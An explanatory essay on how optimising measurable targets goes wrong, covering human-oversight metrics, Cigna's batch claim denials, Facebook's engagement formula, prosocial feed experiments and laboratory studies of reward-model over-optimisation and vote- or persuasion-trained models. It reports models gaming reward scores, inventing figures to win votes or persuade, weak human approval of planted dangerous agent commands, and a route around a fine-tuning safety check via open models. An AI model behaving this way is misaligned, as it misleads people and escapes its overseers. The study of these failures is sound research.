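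The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act are not counts, but regulators will need a way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Checklists cost much less, so there will be pressure to accept a record of who reviewed each decision. Article 14 comes close to a count for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities. An agency could document this with two signatures per match.

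Companies also publish figures on human involvement. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* said that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In April, Google had said that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Both figures can be true, because an engineer can steer a change that AI writes. If engineers approve all the AI's code, a third figure, the share of code with human approval, would be 100 per cent.

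Google offered the 88 per cent as evidence of how far AI had automated its research. It is reasonable evidence of that, but it would be a poor measure of oversight. The figure would fall if AI needed less help, even if engineers checked its work just as carefully, and it would stay the same if they kept giving instructions but stopped reading the code.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used software to screen claims for certain tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. The software checked each patient's diagnosis against the conditions for which Cigna would pay for that test or treatment, and sent the mismatches to company doctors to deny. Internal documents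 showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

If a doctor signed every denial, the rate of human review was 100 per cent. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours. According to a later article reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards at the time allowed four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. At that pace, the same claims would have kept nearly 60 doctors busy full time for two months. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. The company also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many batch cases they had cleared, which gave them a reason to go faster.

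Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews came after treatment. When two members sued, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reports.

The documents don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and a well-made list could be right nearly every time. But the doctors' signatures would have added nothing to that accuracy, because doctors who never opened a file would have signed just as readily if the list had been full of mistakes.

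### Why reviewers defer

More time would help only if people can spot the software's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy the first kind by having a person approve everything. The other two require more, but they assume that people can oversee algorithms well, and Green finds that the evidence mostly contradicts this. People often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong. They also override it when it is right, and studies of American judges who use risk scores suggest that many of their overrides make decisions worse.

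Green also discusses a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. When a fault made the software show some incorrect scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They presumably did better because they had other information about the families. According to former colleagues, Cigna's doctors had only what the software sent them. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary can check whether it makes sense, but can't tell what it leaves out.

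*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

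Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check that it sells, so it had an interest in finding a low rejection rate. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes would not have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own files. The decline over a session could be partly because testers who clicked through requests quickly reached the fiftieth sooner. Even if the true rejection rate were three times as high, people would still have approved most dangerous commands.

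Two such reviewers would be better than one, but perhaps not by much. If each independently caught 13.6 per cent of errors, together they would catch about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if the same errors tended to fool both. Checking faces is a different task, so these numbers can't predict how the EU's two-person rule will work, but they show why a second reviewer's approval adds less assurance than the first's.

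In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people review a whole plan more carefully than a series of individual commands.

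Workload probably explains some of the deference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Those who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Another thought that following an agent's reasoning too closely defeated the purpose of using one.

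Article 14 addresses automation bias mainly by requiring that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law focuses on AI providers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Cigna's doctors did not have time to open a file, and an on-screen warning about the bias would not have changed that.

### When people approve less and interrupt more

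A low review count can also hide good oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's report. Anyone who measured oversight by counting approvals would conclude that experienced users had become careless.

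But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible because someone who approves every step in advance has little reason to interrupt. Claude Code's settings at the time required manual approval unless the user changed them, so part of the shift away from manual approval may just be people adjusting the product to their liking.

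The interruption rate is also an imperfect measure, because a longer turn gives people more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were twice as long as beginners', and both groups interrupted at the same rate per minute, the share of turns with an interruption would rise from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. Experienced users might also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. So although the study shows that a fall in approvals need not mean less oversight, it doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes.

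### Measuring whether review works

A better measure would reflect what happens when the system is wrong. One option is to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, as Anthropic did. Another is to check how many of the reviewers' overrides were right. Either can mislead if used alone. In the invented example below, four reviewers each check 1,000 refusals of benefits, 50 of which are wrong.

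| Reviewer | Refusals overridden | Wrong refusals caught | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | – | 50 |
| Overrides only obvious errors | 10 | 18% | 90% | 42 |
| Reads every file | 50 | 80% | 80% | 20 |
| Overrides half at random | 500 | 50% | 5% | 500 |

All four reviewers have reviewed 100 per cent of their cases. The second ranks highest by the share of overrides that were right, but missed 41 of the 50 errors. Ranking by catch rate correctly puts the third first, but it also puts the reviewer who tosses a coin above the second, who did far less damage. The reviewers can be compared fairly only by using both measures.

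An agency can test reviewers by planting errors in the cases they check. Because the tester knows the right answers, the agency can see what reviewers miss without waiting for an appeal or a disaster. The method works less well for mistakes that nobody has thought of yet, and it takes many trials. If the true catch rate were about 14 per cent, an agency would need around 180 planted errors to estimate it to within five percentage points. With 20 per reviewer, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so a bonus for individual catch rates would mostly reward luck.

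If the catch rate became a target, managers who wanted a good score could plant errors that are easy to see. Reviewers could learn what the planted cases look like and watch for those. They could also reject anything slightly unusual, which would raise the catch rate but harm people whose cases were fine. Frequent tests might also keep reviewers more alert than they would be when real errors are rare. This would help while the tests continued, but the score would overstate how well people review without them.

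Overrides that prove right come from real cases, so they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant in a test. But it is hard to find out which overrides were right. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software rated low-risk, nobody will learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers can sometimes estimate the answer from similar defendants whom other judges released, but a court's own records won't contain it.

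Reviewers rewarded for the share of their overrides that proved right would do best by overriding only when certain, like the second reviewer in the table. Rewarding the number of overrides would encourage needless ones. If an agency also judged overrides by whether a second run of the same software agreed with them, it would again be measuring how much reviewers defer to the software.

A final check is whether people can get wrong decisions reversed, and whether they do. American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of them, according to PBS News Hour. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal the denials that its doctors signed in batches. People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of denials that were wrong.

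*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers what would make them give coding agents more autonomy, and 59 per cent of the responses called for agents whose actions were limited, visible or reversible. People can still undo a reversible action if they notice a mistake after approving it. But a company with a target for the share of reversible actions could meet it by keeping backups of everything, without ever checking that it can restore them.

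The number of reversals would be a poor target, whether insurers were rewarded for few or for many. An insurer rewarded for few could make appeals slow and confusing, while one rewarded for many could refuse more valid claims and then pay them on appeal. Even without such incentives, reversals can come late. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test taken by Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test necessary seven months after he had taken it.

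## Social media feeds ranked for social goals: company records and field experiments

Each time a person opens a social media feed, software scores the available posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. It makes far too many of these decisions for anyone to review. Companies have mostly scored posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, comments, shares and similar actions. In 2018 Facebook changed its scoring with the stated aim of improving people's well-being. This is the clearest case of AI optimising a social measure at scale. Researchers have since built scores from measures of political hostility and tested them on volunteers' feeds.

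### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and Fortune reported at the end of the month that the changes had cut that time by roughly 5 per cent.

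Facebook needed to define meaningful interactions in a way that let software count them. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the scoring system they found in internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

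A hostile comment could earn as many points as a kind one. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things white people say. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If only half of those comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 240,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti depended on Facebook for traffic, so he had an interest in changing the formula, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously.

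By the company's measures, the change worked fairly well. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed a steep decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

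People who wrote for the feed adapted to it. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new formula had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties may prefer blaming an algorithm to admitting that they chose to campaign negatively. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

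### The price of an angry face

The best evidence about the formula comes from what happened when Facebook changed one of its weights. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes internal documents about the angry emoji, which was initially worth five likes. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use it on posts they disliked, but each use made Facebook more likely to show similar posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

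Facebook cut the weight of an angry emoji to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry emoji may not explain all of these results. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been posting to game the score because even a full stop was worth 15 likes.

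The same documents include a practical example of a heavy tail. A typical post scored a few hundred, but the formula had no upper limit and a few posts scored as much as a billion. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the score. That was enough to push an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top.

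Facebook also used the score to decide which repairs to make. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for political and health topics and only in a few countries. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if it materially reduced the score for meaningful interactions. Repairing a faulty score will often lower it, so this rule would tend to block the most important repairs.

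### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected much of this account. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the reporting relied on selective quotes and that a company can have good reasons not to adopt every idea its researchers suggest. In an October 2021 note, quoted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, Zuckerberg pointed out that the company had made the 2018 change knowing people would spend less time on Facebook. He called it "deeply illogical" to think Facebook promoted anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to harmful content.

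This is a reasonable answer to the accusation that Facebook set out to make people angry, but a company with good intentions can still choose a bad score. Facebook's motives also seem to have been mixed, since the internal documents show it was worried about a fall in comments and original posts during 2017.

Meta (2023), formerly Facebook, told the US Senate that it doesn't evaluate staff on any single metric, and that it wouldn't consider a team successful if engagement and problematic content both rose. That may be true of how Meta pays people, but Stepanov's memo describes a different kind of pressure, in which the company uses a metric to decide which products to launch.

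A company spokesperson also told CBS News, for *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, that American polarisation had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good objection to blaming the 2018 change for the general state of politics. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated many news pages, but Nieman Lab noted that this might have happened anyway. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but the count started after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, before Facebook made its change.

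On balance, this looks like a modest Goodhart failure. The new formula produced more of the interactions it counted than there would have been without it, but users reported worse feeds and at least some politicians became more hostile. The main reason for doubt is that outsiders have seen only the documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee, and mostly in selections made by journalists.

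### From a political science survey to a ranking score

Facebook's points depended on how people reacted to a post, but a societal objective function can score the post's content instead. Jia, Lam and colleagues introduced the term in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) and built one such function from survey measures that political scientists already used.

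The measures cover eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of politicised facts. Political scientists designed them to assess people. Jia and colleagues adapted them to assess how far a post would promote each attitude among its readers, which is a less well-tested use.

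They wrote a codebook, a set of rules for rating posts, which gives each post 1, 2 or 3 points for each of eight attitudes, so the total runs from 8 to 24. For dislike of the other party, a rater looks for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets 1 point, one of them gets 2, and both get 3. A post that insults the other party in exaggerated terms and hints that people can't be trusted might get 3 points for dislike, 2 for distrust and 1 for each of the other six attitudes, for a total of 11.

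Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely. The team then gave the same rules to GPT-4, a language model, whose scores correlated with the human scores at 0.75. To rank a feed, the software puts the highest-scoring posts at the bottom.

Jia and colleagues tested this on a mock feed of 60 posts. Among 1,380 Americans with a party preference, those whose feed used the human ratings disliked the other party 0.25 standard deviations less than those whose feed was ranked by engagement. The effect was the same size in a second experiment with 558 people, which used GPT-4's ratings. Participants did not enjoy the feed any less. But they spent only about seven minutes on it in the first experiment and answered the questions straight afterwards, so the effect might have been gone by the next day.

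### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the idea on people's real feeds. They did not need the cooperation of X, formerly Twitter, because the 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension. It intercepted their feed before it appeared on screen and sent it to the researchers' server for re-ranking, which took about three seconds.

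A language model flagged each political post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers altered them for a week. In one experiment they pushed the flagged posts far down the feed, and in a parallel one they inserted extra flagged posts that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

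| Change relative to the control group (0–100 scales) | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-degree gain in warmth, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the results are more convincing because the effects went in opposite directions in the two experiments, and because most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey, so they were probably brief.

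Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, reposted or liked posts, or wrote their own. They suggest that a platform could use this ranking with little harm to its business. However, participants shown fewer flagged posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, against 0.74 per cent in the control group. That difference could be due to chance. A larger study could help show whether the ranking reduces reposting, which would matter to a platform.

 

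### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer test. They used a similar browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. Of 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds. The others each got one of five new rankings, three of which the researchers had chosen through an open competition:

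- One moved up posts and comments with "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
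- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect that would move an average person past about 1 per cent of the population. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one fell by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth.

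That reduction came partly from participants warming to the other party and partly from their cooling towards their own. If someone rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25, the gap of 50 falls to 48.5 whether they warm to the other party by 1.5 degrees or cool towards their own by the same amount. People who want less hostility between parties may not care whether voters also become less fond of their own party.

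Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Even the ranking that added news did not leave people better informed. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Daily time on X rose by about 20 seconds, while time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds and time on Reddit by about 12.

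Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one result this unlikely. The fall in polarisation is more believable because the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. However, earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which tried chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues tested different changes, which may explain the different results.

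It is also unclear how much a less polarised public would help democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their own null result on violence is consistent with that view.

### What happens when writers notice

Neither field experiment found a Goodhart failure. The feeds scored better on the researchers' measures of content, and hostility between parties also fell slightly. The researchers measured hostility by surveying participants about their feelings. The ranking did not use these surveys, so they served as a held-out measure. Counting flagged posts alone would not have shown whether participants felt differently.

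The experiments also couldn't have produced the failure Facebook saw, in which people changed their posts to suit the ranking. A politician with a million followers on X would not notice that a few dozen of them used a browser extension, and would have no reason to write differently. The researchers therefore tested their scores on posts by people who weren't trying to raise them. Facebook, however, changed the feed for everyone, and the Polish party had adapted within 15 months.

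Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in a feed are hostile, and the software catches 90 per cent of them. Ranking those 9 lower leaves 1 hostile post near the top. If the ranking applied to everyone, writers might learn to express the same contempt without name-calling or exaggeration. If they successfully disguised half of their hostile posts, the software would miss those 5 and 10 per cent of the other 5, leaving 5.5 near the top. In both cases, the platform would count zero flagged posts near the top. Language models would make such disguises easy, because a campaign could have one model rewrite a post until another model gave it a good score.

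Adaptation could also make the rankings work better. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and journalists would write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people, and that less polarised users would share less polarising material. They also expect larger effects if a platform applied the rankings on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These effects are plausible, but judging by the Facebook records, writers do whatever raises the score with the least effort. A party with nothing constructive to offer may therefore change only its tone.

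A platform-wide trial would have to measure which kind of adaptation dominates. The platform could randomly assign whole regions or language communities, whose members mostly read each other. Assigning individual users wouldn't work, since most writers would have readers in both groups. The trial could run for at least a year or two to give writers time to adapt, and people would need to re-rate random samples of posts throughout. If GPT-4's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.75 to 0.4, writers would probably be learning to game its ratings.

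Such a trial would have to be very large to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. If just 1 per cent of the variation in polarisation lay between regions, the platform would need about 175 regions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect, even if it surveyed everyone in each region. Comparing each region's polarisation with its earlier level would reduce that number. Only a very large platform could run the trial, and it would have to publish results that might embarrass it.

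### Who chooses the values

Jonathan Stray, who led the 2026 experiment, had earlier argued more broadly that companies could limit the harm their optimising systems do to communities by monitoring established measures of well-being and giving the people affected a role in governing the systems (Stray, 2020). *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) notes that governments already use such measures, which combine people's reports of how they feel with statistics such as the unemployment rate. These measures are harder to change than a count of comments, and they cover things that no feed would otherwise take into account.

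Measures of well-being also change slowly and for many reasons, so a company would struggle to tell whether a new ranking had affected them. It would be tempted to optimise a faster-changing measure that predicts well-being instead. Facebook did much the same in 2018, when it turned research on well-being into a ranking system that gave posts points for comments. Monitoring well-being is a diagnostic use, and would remain one only if the company did not reward teams for the results.

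Somebody also has to decide what counts as well-being, or as a healthy democracy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that the people who define the metrics have considerable influence over what the system does, and suggests involving a range of groups in choosing them. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but people who lose reach under a new ranking have no easy way to check whether he was right.

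Such choices can be political. For example, the codebook of Jia and colleagues counts opposition to cooperation between the parties as an anti-democratic attitude, but a voter who believes the other party is about to abolish fair elections might think refusing to cooperate is democratic. Anger raises a post's score too, and one Facebook employee pointed out during the emoji debate that posts that anger people might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

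Piccardi and colleagues found that their ranking affected Democrats and Republicans about equally, and they describe it as bipartisan. That is reassuring about its effect on readers, but the ranking could still have pushed down one party's posts more than the other's. Jia and colleagues respond to the general worry about such rankings by arguing that feeds already promote values implicitly, usually engagement. They would prefer to make the values explicit and adjustable, and suggest that the public could help choose them.

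Another option is to let each user choose a ranking. Members of Stray's team are building tools to offer rankings like theirs to users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Nobody would then have to accept a company's idea of a healthy feed. But the people who choose a calmer feed may be those who were already least hostile, and politicians would have little reason to change their posts unless a large share of their readers switched.

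## Laboratory experiments: AI trained on votes, persuasion and welfare scores

The feed experiments used AI to judge posts that people had written. In the laboratory, researchers have also trained AI systems to write messages or design policies that score as high as possible on a social measure. They can then track how something the training didn't reward, such as accuracy, changes as the score rises.

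### The over-optimisation curve

Developers often train a chatbot against a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a model is optimised too heavily against these predictions. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against the imitations, and recorded the scores from both the imitations and the large model.

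The imitation's score kept rising, but the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell. In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks the best one. The true reward, measured from its starting level, then follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The constant α reflects how much the imitation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula is R = d(α − β log d).

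If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gives a true reward of about 0.75, and picking the best of 150 gives 1. With 22,000 answers the true reward falls back to 0.75, and with 24 million the pick is no better than an answer chosen at random. A developer who tested the method with up to 150 answers would therefore have seen only improvement.

Larger imitations, trained on more data, withstood more optimisation. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reported a similar rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reported that combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some of their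 errors.

The 2022 study used a model's score as the true reward, so its curve can't show how soon real people's opinions would start to worsen. Heavy-tailed errors can also cause a similar fall, but at a different point.

### Candidates competing for simulated votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win votes. They gave the models the biographies of 1,024 candidates for the US Congress and told them to write campaign statements that were as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography. For each candidate, a model wrote two statements, and 20 simulated voters chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all the voters, following a different character description for each.

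In one training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the statement most voters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In the other, *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each voter thought of the two statements. El and Zou then tested the models on another 1,024 candidates.

The researchers used GPT-4o to look for side effects. It labelled a statement as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the material given to the model that wrote it, and as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

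| Model and training | Votes won against the untrained model | Statements with unsupported figures | Populist statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

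El and Zou report in their summary that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. But the 4.9-point gain was Llama's, while both increases came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The increases are also relative to a low starting point, so 22.3 per cent more disinformation means about 13 more statements out of 1,024. Chance could explain a difference that small in any one comparison, although all four comparisons went in the same direction.

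The test for disinformation is also crude. It would flag a correct statistic that wasn't in the biography, and miss a lie that contained no numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won even more votes, by about 5 to 6 points on average, but disinformation did not change on average. So the models could win votes without inventing more figures, and whether they invented more depended on the audience. The rise in populist language is a firmer result because it appeared in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. It's less clear that this rise is always harmful. El and Zou treat it as a failure because populist language oversimplifies issues and divides people, but they accept that populism can reflect real public feeling.

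### What simulated voters leave out

Some of the voters were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. A single model played all the voters, so the trained models may partly have learned the prose style that model tended to vote for.

The voters also saw only the two statements, with no biography to check them against and no journalist or opponent to point out false claims. An invented statistic could therefore win votes but was very unlikely to lose any. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

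They did test one of their sales models on people. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 per cent of the time. Simulated customers had preferred it by almost the same margin. This suggests simulated audiences can predict what appeals to real readers, at least when neither can check the claims. The test didn't measure how voters would respond over a campaign.

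When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. A campaign could avoid that check by using an open model, as El and Zou did.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence about real people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale. They also used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

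To train for persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. With two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Picking the best of 12 replies is very mild optimisation compared with the levels shown on the over-optimisation curve.

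Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence also made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. As in the contest with elite debaters, the number of claims seems to be what persuades people. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

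The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16 per cent inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive systems would therefore hear about three times the average number of accurate claims, but about seven times the average number of inaccurate ones.

The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive. The participants were paid to take part, whereas few voters may be willing to listen to 22 claims about a policy.

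### When votes and welfare scores worked

Two earlier projects had more favourable results. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used AI to design taxes for a simulated economy. Workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. An AI planner set the income tax rates and shared out the revenue, while the workers learned to respond. One of the planner's scores was equality multiplied by total income.

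As with the product in V-Dem's index, the planner can't sacrifice equality or income completely, but it can trade one for the other. For instance, a society with an equality of 0.6 and an income of 1,000 scores 600. If income rises to 1,300 while equality falls to 0.5, the score rises to 650.

The workers learned to game the taxes, for example by alternating between high and low incomes to reduce what they owed. The planner still found a better balance of equality and income than the standard tax rules the researchers compared it with. An earlier version of the paper reported a 16 per cent improvement. The planner also found the best tax in a simple economy where economists already know what it is.

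It is encouraging that the planner kept improving its score while people in the model adapted to avoid its taxes. But the simulation contains very little that the score could leave out. It has no secret ballot, free press or children's education for the planner to damage.

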